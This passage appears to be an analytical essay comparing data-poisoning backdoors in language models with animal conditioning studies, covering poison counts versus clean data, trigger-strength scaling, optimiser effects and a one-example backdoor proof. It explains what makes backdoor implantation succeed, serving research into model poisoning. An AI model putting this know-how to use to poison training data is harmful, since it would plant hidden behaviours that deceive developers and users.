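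At least two explanations could reconcile this with the poisoning results. Wei and colleagues used graded measures of memory, which can detect a modest loss, whereas Souly and colleagues mostly looked at backdoors that far exceeded the threshold for success. With 250 documents, the rise in perplexity was more than four times that threshold, so some dilution could have gone unnoticed.

The models also had to learn different things. A passage from a book puts ordinary words in a particular order, and millions of similar sentences in the clean text interfere with learning that order. A backdoor attaches one response to one unusual feature, and every poisoned document teaches the same association. The assumption that clean text doesn't interfere is therefore much more accurate for a rare trigger than for a biography, though it would be less accurate for a trigger that also occurs in clean data.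 Nobody has compared the two kinds of learning in the same training run, with the same measure, while increasing the clean data.

### When the learner reaches its optimum

The derivation so far describes a learner during training. Some theories of backdoors instead start with a learner that has already found the weights with the lowest average error over all its data. That average depends on the proportions of poisoned and clean data, so the poison share is part of these theories from the start.

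Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solve a case of this kind exactly. Their learner is a classifier that separates two clouds of data points. The attacker takes a fraction f of the points in one cloud, moves each a distance s in a fixed direction, and gives them the other cloud's label. The shift is the trigger, s is its strength, and the wrong label is the payload. Seddik and Seddik ask how strong the trigger must be to reach a given attack success rate when f is small.

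The analysis starts with a linear classifier, which scores each input by a weighted sum of its features. Poisoned points make up a share f of the training data and carry a trigger of strength s. They shift the weights in the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to fs. A triggered test point lies a distance s along that direction, so the shift moves its score towards the wrong label by an amount proportional to fs². To keep the same success rate, fs² must stay constant, so the required trigger strength is proportional to f^(−1/2). An attacker who poisons a hundredth as large a share of the data therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong.

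Networks can also learn features, meaning that training changes what their internal units respond to. Seddik and Seddik represent this by adding a unit that squares an input's component along the trigger's direction. Least-squares training gives this unit a weight proportional to fs². The unit's response to a triggered point is proportional to s², so the push is now proportional to fs⁴. The trigger strength needed therefore scales as f^(−1/4), so cutting the share f to a hundredth requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong.

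The researchers assumed that the unit points exactly along the trigger's direction. When they let gradient descent find the direction, the overlap was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They tested both scaling laws on synthetic data and three image datasets, and the fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. On handwritten digits, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squaring unit and 15% without it.

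Seddik and Seddik's result does not yield a constant count, although they present it as the theoretical counterpart of one. Feature learning lets an attacker make up for a lower share with a smaller increase in trigger strength than it would otherwise take, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger in every corpus. With s fixed, both fs² and fs⁴ are proportional to f, so the attacker must keep the share constant, and the count must grow in proportion to the clean data. To offset the 22-fold fall in share between the standard corpora for Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, an attacker would, under this theory, need either 22 times as many poisoned documents or a trigger 2.2 times as strong.

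The theory could hardly produce a count of exposures, because it assumes unlimited data and describes the attack only by its share and strength. The tests of the exponents also used shares of 1% to 36% of one class, thousands of times higher than those in the pretraining experiments.

Share matters in this model because the clean data interfere with the trigger. The clean points scatter in every direction, including the trigger's, so many of them contain a little of the trigger along with the correct label. These points counteract the poisoned examples' effect on the weights, and they do so more strongly as their number grows. The trigger strength needed increases with the clean data's scatter along the trigger's direction and falls to zero as that scatter disappears. (The paper's discussion states the opposite relation, which contradicts its own formula.) A word absent from the clean data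 is like a direction with no scatter. In the simple Rescorla–Wagner case, even a fully trained learner would bring such a trigger to its maximum associative strength at any share above zero.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses another classifier fitted to its optimum, with a penalty on large weights, and the poison share again appears directly in the solution. Raising the share can help the attacker by aligning the classifier more closely with a weak trigger, but it can reduce alignment with a strong one.

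A dataset's share of the training mixture can also matter because a network has limited capacity. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. The researchers explain this by modelling a learner that allocates a fixed capacity to whatever reduces its average error most. Below a critical share, storing biographies reduces that error less than learning more about web text does.

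In the same experiments, as the share of biographies fell from 80% to 40%, the number of training steps needed to reach a target accuracy rose in inverse proportion. Halving the share doubled the steps, so the number of exposures needed stayed roughly constant. Below 40%, the steps needed grew exponentially or faster as the share fell, so the number of exposures needed rose too.

A backdoor that switches the output to German needs far less storage than 320,000 biographies, so capacity is unlikely to explain much at the model sizes Souly and colleagues used. It might matter for a small model or a very detailed payload. Lelle found that a backdoor weakened when the added weights had less capacity, which is some evidence for this, but that experiment never varied the clean data.

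### Do larger models make up for dilution?

The constant count in the main pretraining experiment could also be a coincidence, with the greater efficiency of larger models cancelling the dilution from their larger corpora. This explanation doesn't require non-interference.

Larger models seem to learn more per example. Chang and colleagues found that an exposure to a fact raised its probability more in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one. The gain was about the same whether the model had already seen 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. Wei and colleagues also found that an 8-billion-parameter model memorised text after fewer repetitions than a 1-billion-parameter model did.

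The evidence on backdoors specifically is weaker. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, with up to 2% of them poisoned. Only one of the three datasets contained a backdoor, in which the year mentioned in the prompt determined whether the model wrote safe or vulnerable code. On the other two, larger models picked up significantly more of the unwanted behaviour after five passes through the data. The trend on the backdoor dataset was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

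The Gemma 2 family appeared to show the opposite trend on the two datasets without a backdoor, with larger models less susceptible. Excluding it made the backdoor trend significant after most passes through the data, but choosing which family to exclude after seeing the results makes that finding less convincing. Bowen and colleagues offer sample efficiency as only one possible explanation of their results. Another is that fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from larger models. Because every dataset had 5,000 examples, the number and share of poisoned examples rose together, so the study tests the effect of model size but not of dilution.

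Sample efficiency can't explain the experiments on a single model. Nothing about Llama or Pythia changed to offset the extra clean data, yet the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly the same.

Dilution by clean data may still play a part in the main experiment. If clean data had no effect and larger models learned more from each document, larger models should have needed fewer poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues saw roughly the same learning curves at every size, and they point out that even a slight dilution by clean data, offset by larger models' greater efficiency, would fit this result. The experiment could also have missed a modest fall in the number needed, because it tested no counts between 100 and 250.

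### Optimisers that rescale rare gradients

Most developers train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam sets the step size for each weight based on that weight's recent gradients. If it takes larger steps for weights that are seldom active, it might protect a rare trigger from dilution.

In simple cases, how well even plain gradient descent learns a class of examples depends on the number of exposures. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) considers a class that makes up a fraction f of the data and has its own weights. Each update averages over all the data, so the class contributes in proportion to f. After t updates with step size a, the remaining distance to the target is (1 − af)ᵗ of the original distance. With a = 0.1, a share of 1% over 1,000 updates leaves 37%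 of the distance, and so does a share of 0.1% over 10,000 updates, because f × t is 10 in both cases. If a corpus grows tenfold while the poison count stays the same, the share falls to a tenth and one pass through the data takes ten times as many updates, so the model learns the backdoor to about the same extent.

Adam behaves more like sign descent, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in whichever direction reduces the error. In the same calculation, progress under sign descent depends on the number of updates and not on f. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam improved on words of every frequency. They saw the same difference after adding about 10,000 rare classes of five images each to a set of handwritten digits.

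Those results concern words the model has to predict, whereas a trigger is a word the model reads. The difference matters because training slightly lowers a rare output word's probability whenever it isn't the next word, so the word receives a gradient at every update. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) shows that Adam handles these gradients badly. Adam divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient size, which for a rare word is largest just after the word appears. It therefore shrinks the large upward step, then enlarges the many small downward steps that follow as the measure decays.

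In a small language model trained on artificial data, Kar found that training with Adam gave the rarest tokens, on average, about 7% of the probability that their frequency warranted, compared with about 80% for plain gradient descent with momentum. The effect almost vanished when Adam averaged over a longer stretch of past gradients. Kar expects it to affect only extremely rare tokens in pretraining with very large batches, but many more in fine-tuning with small batches. Adam might therefore hinder a backdoor whose payload consists of rare tokens, but it would have little effect on one whose payload is in ordinary German.

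A weight that only the trigger uses, however, receives no gradient between poisoned updates, so nothing pushes it back. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square, and moves the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. If a poisoned batch produces a gradient g after a long gap, m is proportional to g and √v to its size, so the size cancels. With common settings (0.9 for the first average and 0.95 for the second), the weight moves a total of about 5.8 times the learning rate over the following updates, whether g came from one poisoned document or from a hundred in the same batch.

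This would explain the batch-density result, in which models needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues also plotted success against the number of updates. The densest batches held five times as many poisoned examples as the sparsest, but models needed only slightly fewer updates with them. The number of poisoned updates needed therefore varied much less than the number of poisoned examples.

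Plain error correction does not predict the density result. Ten examples in one batch act on the same initial error, so they add 10k to V, or 0.10 when k is 0.01. Ten examples processed one at a time add slightly less, 0.096, because each one reduces the error for the next. Packing examples into one batch should therefore reduce the number needed by a few.

But the calculation for Adam also implies that spacing out the poisoned batches makes each one more effective. A weight that receives the same gradient in every batch moves by about one learning rate per update. If the gradient comes only in every fifth batch, each poisoned update moves the weight about 2.2 times as far, so the backdoor should need fewer than half as many of these updates. Souly and colleagues compared these two frequencies and found that the backdoor needed the same number of poisoned examples at both.

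| Explanation | More clean data, same model | More poison in each poisoned batch | Clean batches between poisoned ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference with plain gradient descent | No change | Slightly fewer examples needed | No change |
| Sample efficiency of larger models | More examples needed | No prediction | No prediction |
| Adam, on weights that only the trigger uses | No more examples needed | More examples needed | Fewer examples needed |
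| Measured by Souly and colleagues | Hardly any change | More examples needed | No change |

None of the explanations matches every measurement. Non-interference is the best single account of the constant count because it correctly predicts the effects of clean data and spacing, but it does not explain the density result. One reason for the mismatches may be that most of a network's weights serve many inputs at once. Clean text supplies those weights with gradients at every update, which sets Adam's step size for them. A poisoned example then has about the same effect as it would under plain gradient descent. In that case, Adam would not produce the predicted benefit of spacing and could not explain the density result.

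The density result may instead come from the network's many layers. The poisoned examples in a batch all act on the same weights and push them in nearly the same direction. The update then changes the network's internal features, and poisoned examples in later batches can build on that change. This explanation would fit the suggestion by Souly and colleagues about successive updates, and it would apply under any optimiser. An experimenter could separate this effect from Adam's rescaling by implanting the same backdoor with Adam and with plain gradient descent while varying how many poisoned examples share a batch. None of these poisoning studies made that comparison.

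## Trial spacing and contingency in animals

Poisoned networks seem to learn according to the number of exposures, but recent experiments show that mice learn very differently. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not predict this result because it has no term for the time between trials. Under the rule, a dog should need about the same number of pairings of tone and food whether they come one minute apart or ten.

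### A tenth of the pairings, ten times as far apart

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect a drop of sugar water about a second after a brief tone. Nineteen mice had about 60 seconds between trials, and another nineteen had about 600. Both groups had sessions of about an hour, so the first group got 50 pairings a day and the second got six. As the mice learned, they began to lick after the tone but before the sugar water arrived, and the researchers used this licking to estimate when each mouse had learned.

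The mice with 60-second gaps needed an average of 94 pairings to learn (excluding two that never learned), and the mice with 600-second gaps needed 8.8. Total training time (in this table, the number of pairings multiplied by the interval between rewards) was about the same for both groups, so having a tenth as many pairings in that time did not slow learning. Smaller groups with other gaps fitted the same pattern, except at the longest gap.

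| Gap between trials | Pairings needed | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 100 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 101 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 85 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 89 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

As the interval between rewards grew from 30 to 600 seconds, the number of pairings the mice needed to learn fell in proportion. If that trend had continued to a one-hour interval, they would have learned after 1.3 pairings, but they needed 3.6.

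The same scaling appeared when the outcome was a shock. Mice with 135 seconds between shocks learned to freeze at the tone after a third as many pairings as mice with 45 seconds between them.

A mouse may learn before it starts to lick, so Burke and colleagues also measured the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward learning. Dopamine began to respond to the tone well before the mice began to lick, after 36 pairings with 60-second gaps and 3.6 with 600-second gaps. The tenfold difference therefore appeared in the dopamine response before it appeared in licking.

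Long gaps change other things besides the time between rewards, and the researchers tested several of these:

- **Fewer pairings a day.** Mice that had 60-second gaps but only six pairings a day learned as slowly as other mice with 60-second gaps.
- **More time in the chamber.** Some of these mice stayed in the chamber for another 55 minutes after their six pairings, and they also learned slowly. This counts against the explanation that suits the Rescorla–Wagner rule best, in which the chamber loses associative strength during long gaps and so competes less with the tone.
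- **Other tones in the gap.** Mice with 600-second gaps heard a different tone, without a reward, about once a minute. They still learned in nine pairings.
- **Other rewards in the gap.** Mice that got chocolate milk twice in each 600-second gap needed 12 pairings. If any reward had counted, they should have needed about 27.

The researchers then kept the gaps at 60 seconds but rewarded only half the tones, which doubled the average time between rewards. These mice needed 45 rewarded pairings, about half as many as when every tone was rewarded. When only a tenth of the tones were rewarded, the dopamine response appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four that mice with 600-second gaps needed. Unrewarded tones should slow an error-correcting learner, because each one weakens the association.

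### Learning backwards from rewards

Burke and colleagues explain these results with a model in which learning runs backwards from each reward. When a reward arrives, the model updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward follows the tone:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

For example, if a tone came before 90% of rewards, and tones were twice as common as rewards, a reward would follow 45% of tones.

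The model updates the overall frequencies of tones and rewards continuously, but it updates P(tone | reward) only when a reward arrives. The calculation makes sense only if all the estimates cover the same stretch of the past. When rewards are rare, each one therefore has to change P(tone | reward) by more. If the continuous estimates have a learning rate α₀ for each short time step dt, and rewards come an interval I apart, the learning rate for each reward must be

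α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(I/dt)

For short intervals, this is close to α₀I/dt, so ten times the interval gives about ten times the learning per reward. With the parameter values that best fit the mouse data, α is about 1.3% for 60-second intervals and 11% for 600-second intervals. It reaches only 51% for one-hour intervals, because a learning rate can't go above 100%. This levelling-off may account for some of the shortfall at one hour.

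The model fitted the number of pairings better than two other established models, both of which needed more total training time as the gaps grew. One of those two came closer when the researchers made its learning rate rise with the interval, but its theory doesn't explain why the rate should rise. The same laboratory developed the better-fitting model, so tests by other groups would be valuable. The behavioural result doesn't depend on the model being right.

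### How general is the scaling?

Psychologists had seen strong effects of spacing decades earlier. In the 1970s, John Gibbon and colleagues trained 41 groups of pigeons to peck at a lit key, varying both the time from the light to the food and the gap between trials. In 1981, Gibbon and Peter Balsam combined these results with those of 11 other experiments. They found that the number of pairings needed for learning depended on the average time between rewards divided by the time from cue to reward. Over most of the range, doubling this ratio halved the number of pairings.

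In 2000, C. R. Gallistel and Gibbon built this into a theory of conditioning based on rates. In their theory, an animal estimates how often rewards come during the cue and how often they come overall, and it learns faster when the first rate is much higher than the second. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, writes the resulting law as

pairings needed = k / (ι − 1)

where ι is the ratio of the two rates and k is a constant that has to be measured. The mice with 60-second gaps give a k of about 5,400 and those with 600-second gaps about 5,100, so either group's result predicts the other's quite well. But k is about 20 times larger for these mice than for pigeons and rats, and Gallistel leaves open whether the species, the delay after the tone or the clamp that held the mice's heads explains this.

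The ratio law and Burke and colleagues' rule make different predictions about partial reward. If an experimenter leaves out half the rewards, both rates halve and their ratio stays the same, so under the ratio law an animal should need as many rewards as before. Pigeons did, but the mice needed only half as many. Gallistel argues that, for the mice, the real signal was the silent second after the tone, which occurred only on trials that ended in a reward. If so, leaving out rewards raises the ratio, which would reconcile the law with the mouse result, but Gallistel made this argument after the result was known.

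In rats, the scaling looks weaker. Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, trained 14 groups with ratios from 1.5 to 300. The ratio predicted the speed of learning better than either interval alone. But a tenfold increase in the ratio cut the number of pairings needed to learn only four- or fivefold, and the four groups with the highest ratios learned more slowly than the law predicts. Harris and Gallistel suspect these rats were slow to find the food at first. In a separate test, rats took a median of 39 seconds to find their first pellet, a delay that would have made a brief light a much poorer signal of food.

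Other studies of rodents found no effect of the ratio. Austen and Sanderson (2020), in *Cue duration determines response rate but not rate of acquisition*, reanalysed an experiment in which mice learned about a 10-second cue and a 40-second cue. The ratio law predicts faster learning about the shorter cue, but responding emerged at the same rate for both. This is evidence against the ratio law but not against Burke and colleagues' rule, which depends on the time between rewards, not the length of the cue. There is strong evidence that spacing helps animals learn, but the evidence for exact proportionality comes mainly from pigeons and one laboratory's mice.

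### Applying the mouse rule to poisoned data

In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size. We would not expect this if clean data affected a network as time between trials affects a mouse. The largest model trained on about 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so its poisoned documents were about 20 times further apart. On that assumption, if 250 documents were enough for the smallest model, about 12 should have been enough for the largest.

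The larger model's greater sample efficiency can't explain the failed prediction, because it should have lowered the number needed even further. The same researchers' results from single models are also inconsistent with the mouse rule.

| Comparison | Increase in spacing | Number needed under the mouse rule | Number needed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice, 60-second to 600-second gaps | 10 times | Falls from 94 to about 9 | Fell from 94 to 8.8 |
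| Pretraining, smallest to largest model | About 20 times | Falls from 250 to about 12 | Still more than 100 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 100 times | Falls from 50–90 to less than 1 | Still 50 to 90 |
| Pythia, poison in every batch to every fifth batch | 5 times | Falls to a fifth | No change |

Burke and colleagues predicted that if mice simply counted trials, they would need the same number of pairings to learn however long the gaps were, and total training time would grow with the gap. The mice did not learn this way, but the prediction fits Pythia well.

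A network learns from every clean document, so clean documents differ from an empty gap between pairings. Some of the mouse experiments also filled the gap, however. Unrewarded tones didn't slow the mice's learning, and chocolate milk slowed it only slightly. These are the closest equivalents to clean documents in the animal experiments, because they put other cues and outcomes between pairings. Mice kept most of the benefit of spacing under these conditions, while networks showed no benefit.

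The difference probably lies in what sets the size of each learning step. In Burke and colleagues' model, a reward that comes after a long wait produces a larger change. In ordinary gradient descent, the developer schedules the step size in advance, so it doesn't depend on when the trigger last appeared. Adam could in theory enlarge the steps for a rare trigger, but there was no sign of this in Pythia. Gallistel similarly remarks in passing that many closely packed trials lead to fast learning in large language models but not in brains.

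### Updates, examples or tokens

The interval between trials is measured in seconds for a mouse, but for a network it could be measured in updates, examples or tokens. If batches and documents stay about the same size, adding clean data increases all three together, so we get the same failed prediction whichever one we use.

The choice matters more when we ask what counts as one poisoned trial. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, each batch held a single example, so 50 to 90 poisoned examples meant as many poisoned updates. The Llama experiments used batches of 32. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to those results gives about 30 as the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success in a dataset of 1,000, and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The 30 would fall into only about 20 batches, because some would share a batch, but nearly all of the 34 would be in separate batches.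 Poisoned updates would therefore rise by about 70%, and poisoned examples by only 13%.

This supports counting each example as a trial, although the fitted formula is too imprecise to be conclusive. The Pythia results support counting each update instead, but each poisoned batch in those experiments held between about 100 and 500 poisoned examples. Perhaps an example counts as a full trial only when few other poisoned examples share its batch. Tokens have not been tested as the unit, because Souly and colleagues did not compare long poisoned documents with short ones.

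The size of an update also matters. When the researchers steadily lowered Llama's learning rate during fine-tuning, poison at the end of the data worked much less well than with a constant rate. Adding up the learning rates of all the poisoned updates might therefore give a better measure than counting them. It would still be inexact, because in GPT-3.5-turbo the number of examples needed fell less than proportionally as the learning rate rose.

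### Rescorla's contingency experiment

Spacing affects how many pairings an animal needs, but an animal can have many pairings and still not learn to fear a cue. Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, showed this in rats, using a tone as the cue for a shock. One group was equally likely to be shocked with and without the tone. A second group was just as likely as the first to be shocked during the tone, but was never shocked without it. Only the second group learned to fear the tone, although both groups experienced the tone and shock together equally often.

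A second experiment varied the probability of a shock with and without the tone. When the probability during the tone was 0.4, the probability without it was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. The more likely a shock was without the tone, the less the rats feared the tone. Their fear depended on the contingency, meaning how much more likely a shock was with the tone than without it.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same ordering. Divide the session into periods as long as the tone, and treat each one as a trial. The chamber is present on every trial and the tone only on some. Learning settles down when the average error is zero both with and without the tone. If shocks and their absence have the same learning rate, the chamber's strength ends at λ × P(shock | no tone), and the combined strength of chamber and tone ends at λ × P(shock | tone). The tone's own strength is the difference:

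V(tone) = λ[P(shock | tone) − P(shock | no tone)]

With λ = 1, the tone ends at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 in the four conditions.

Gallistel objects that the periods without the tone aren't real trials. Because the shocks came at random moments, nobody can say how many times a shock failed to occur. If we divide the session into shorter and shorter periods, the number of trials without a shock grows without limit, and every associative strength shrinks to zero. This is a serious problem for the rule as a theory of how rats learn, but it doesn't arise for fine-tuning data, which comes in separate, countable examples.

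### Clean examples as trials without the tone

In the fine-tuning experiments, the payload follows every trigger and never appears in a clean example. The contingency is therefore 1 whether clean examples are common or rare, and the equation predicts that the trigger ends up with all the strength and the context with none. Yet when Pallakonda and colleagues used few clean examples, their models often produced the payload without the trigger. The rule can explain this if training stops before the strengths settle, but contingency alone can't.

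Suppose that a model trains on 500 poisoned examples, mixed evenly with clean ones, and that each example closes 1% of the remaining error for the trigger and 1% for the context. These are the strengths at the end of training:

| Clean examples | Context alone | Context and trigger together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 125 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| 4,500 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Adding clean examples hardly changes the response to a triggered request, but it reduces the response to an ordinary request from half strength to nothing. Pallakonda and colleagues found the same difference and link a model's behaviour on ordinary requests to the balance of poisoned and clean examples. On that reading, learning the response depends on the number of poisoned examples, while their share of the training data determines how specific it is to the trigger.

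The equation suggests that specificity depends on the number of clean examples rather than their share of the data. With 500 clean examples, raising the number of poisoned examples from 500 to 2,000 slightly lowers the context's strength, from 0.07 to 0.05. The 161 runs can't easily distinguish the effect of number from that of share, because success was rare below about 1,000 poisoned examples. Among the successful models, nearly all those with the fewest clean examples (795) therefore had more poisoned examples than clean ones. A better test would hold the clean examples at several thousand and raise the number of poisoned examples well above that. If the models began to produce the payload on ordinary requests, the share would matter independently of the number of clean examples.

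In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches that contained only poisoned examples, and the models still wrote English when the trigger was absent. This need not contradict either reading, because the models had already trained on a great deal of clean text, and each poisoned example also contained ordinary English before the trigger, which appeared at a random point.

The training data did not include phrases that merely resembled the trigger, and the models sometimes switched to German when given one. Further training on clean data quickly removed most of these mistakes, but the backdoor faded slowly.

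Rescorla's experiment also suggests adding the payload to some training examples that lack the trigger, a test that neither team's fine-tuning experiments included. If 20% of ordinary questions had German answers, the trigger's final strength would fall from 1 to 0.8, and the context would supply the other 0.2. The model would still answer every triggered question in German, so the attack success rate would stay the same. Only a comparison with the answers to untriggered questions would show the change.

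## One-trial learning, surprise and salience

Animals sometimes learn from a single pairing. A rat that drinks something with a new flavour and falls ill hours later may refuse that flavour from then on. The backdoors in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments took more than 100 documents to form, but researchers have proved that a single poisoned example can implant a backdoor in some simple networks. Whether these one-example backdoors have anything in common with one-trial learning in animals depends on what makes each possible.

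### Tastes, lights, illness and shock

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They then made some rats ill, with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several trials, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had fallen ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, so the team repeated the experiment with the taste and size of food pellets as the cues. Illness made rats avoid the taste, and shock made them avoid the size.

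Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that neither experiment had control groups. Both also used several trials, so illness might have made the rats temporarily wary of any unusual taste, and shock might have done the same for lights and sounds, without the rats linking a particular cue to a particular outcome. Van Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist but wear off quickly, within five minutes of a shock and within six hours of a dose of lithium.

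Miller and Domjan then ran the experiment with a single trial. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received a shock, lithium to make it ill, or a harmless injection of salt water. The next day, the shocked rats got lithium and the lithium rats got a shock, so that both groups had experienced the same two outcomes. In a test four days later, rats almost completely stopped drinking if their light had come before the shock or their taste before the illness. They showed no sign of having learned to associate light with illness or taste with shock.

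### Learning rates for pairs

The Rescorla–Wagner rule allows one-trial learning if αβ is close to 1. With αβ = 0.9 and λ = 1, a cue's associative strength reaches 0.9 after one pairing. But the rule can't produce the pattern in Miller and Domjan's rats, because it gives each cue one salience and each outcome one learning rate. If rats learn faster about a taste than a light when the outcome is illness, α must be higher for the taste. They should then also learn faster about the taste when the outcome is shock, but they learned faster about the light. To fit these results, the rule would need a separate learning rate for each pair of cue and outcome.

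Martin Seligman and other psychologists explained such pairs by evolution, an idea known as preparedness. Poisons usually have a taste, while predators and other sources of pain are easier to see or hear, so natural selection could have made rats quick to learn these connections. Domjan notes that the evidence shows a readiness to fear lights and sounds that precede pain just as much as a readiness to avoid tastes that precede illness. Experiments on adult rats can't by themselves show that this readiness is inborn, because adults have already eaten many meals and could have learned from them.

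A pretrained language model might also learn some pairings of trigger and payload more easily than others. In the sailing club's case, "sonnet" could be an easier trigger for rhyme than "lighthouse", because poems and rhyme already go together in ordinary text. Lelle's backdoor worked less well with a different trigger, but the study used only one payload, so the new trigger may have been weak in general or a poor match for that payload. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations with Garcia and Koelling's design, by pairing each of two triggers with each of two payloads and measuring how many poisoned examples each of the four backdoors needs. None of the poisoning studies discussed so far did this.

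### Sudden learning behind smooth curves

Another possibility is that individual animals often learn in one step and that slow learning curves come from averaging them. Gordon Bower, in *Application of model to PA learning*, proposed a model of this kind for people memorising pairs of items. At any moment a person either knows a pair completely or doesn't know it at all, and on each trial has the same probability c of learning it. After n trials, the fraction of people who know the pair is

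1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

This is the Rescorla–Wagner curve with c in place of αβ. If c is 0.3, 30% of learners know the pair after one trial, 51% after two and 65.7% after three. These are the same numbers as for the dog's tone, although each learner here goes from not knowing the pair to knowing it in a single trial. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts an early warning by the psychologist William Estes that infinitely many kinds of individual curve can produce the same average.

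Records of individual learners can separate the theories. If learning happens in one step, a learner's performance should stay flat until its last error. *A fundamental property of all or none models* tested this and related predictions on seven experiments, including studies of children forming concepts and rats learning a T-shaped maze. The results mostly supported one-step learning, but performance before the last error was not always flat.

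In 2004, C. R. Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam examined individual animals in several kinds of conditioning and found that responding often appeared abruptly. They preferred theories in which an animal gathers evidence about the outcome and starts to respond at full strength once the evidence passes a threshold. In *The acquisition of conditioned responding* (2011), Harris found a more gradual change in 22 rats that received food after a light or a sound on 360 trials. On average, a rat reached 10% of its final response rate on trial 24, with a range from trial 3 to trial 113. One fairly typical rat took another 75 trials to go from 10% to 90%. An error-correction model with a response threshold, below which associative strength (V) produces no behaviour, fitted the individual records just as well as a flexible curve that could have taken the shape of a sudden jump.

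An animal can also learn a task before its behaviour reliably shows it. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, describe mice that had to lick after one tone but not after another. On occasional trials when no reward was available, the mice told the tones apart much earlier in training than they did on ordinary trials. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the mice learned the task within a few dozen trials but took much longer to perform it reliably.

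The pretraining experiments allow a rough check of Bower's version for backdoors. Suppose each poisoned document had the same small chance of implanting the whole backdoor at once. Some models would then acquire it from 100 documents, and others would still lack it after 250. In Souly and colleagues' results, the backdoor formed in none of the eight combinations of model and corpus with 100 documents and in all eight with 250. A chance of about 0.5% per document makes this result most likely, but even then its probability is only about 1 in 800 if we count each combination as a single run.

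A process that builds up over many exposures and then crosses a threshold fits much better. The process could accumulate evidence, as Gallistel and colleagues propose, or increase V, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Chang and colleagues' measurements favour gradual growth in networks, because the probability of an inserted fact rose after each exposure, long before the model could be expected to state it.

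### A proof for one poisoned example

In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single poisoned example can implant a backdoor with high probability. Their proof assumes the attacker knows only general facts, such as the number of training examples, the training method and a limit on the size of clean inputs. Earlier proofs for a single example assumed the attacker knew all the training data.

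The simplest case is a linear classifier. Each input can be drawn as an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature, and the classifier's weights as another arrow. When the classifier gets an example wrong, or only narrowly right, training moves the weights along that example's arrow. If two examples are orthogonal (at right angles), training on one doesn't change the classifier's score for the other. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to almost every other direction. With 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.01, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. Each clean example therefore does very little to undo what the classifier learned from the poisoned example.

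However, these small effects add up. Let n be the number of clean examples, R the length of the longest one and r the length of the poisoned example. Let τ be the largest absolute cosine between the poisoned example and any clean one. The poisoned example raises its own score by an amount proportional to r². The clean examples can lower that score by at most an amount proportional to nτRr, which would happen if they all lowered it as much as possible. To guarantee success, the attacker must therefore make r larger than about nτR. With R = 1 and τ = 0.05, r must exceed about 50 for a thousand clean examples and 5,000 for a hundred thousand.

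That is the worst case, and in Peinemann and colleagues' experiments on image, text and tabular data, attacks succeeded 100% of the time with much smaller examples. The researchers did not study whether a filter would catch the poisoned example, but an example thousands of times larger than the rest would be easy to spot.

If the clean data have no component in the poisoned example's direction, they don't counteract its effect on the classifier. The length the poisoned example needs then depends on the training settings and not on n, and an optimally trained classifier treats clean inputs exactly as it would have without the poison. This is the linear-classifier version of the non-interference that explains why the poison count stays constant.

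Together, k identical copies of the poisoned example raise the score by an amount proportional to kr². In an unused direction, kr² has to exceed a fixed value, so the attacker needs a constant number of copies for a given length r. If clean data also use the direction and interfere, the worst-case number is roughly nτR/r. This grows in proportion to the amount of clean data, so the attacker needs a constant share of the data instead.

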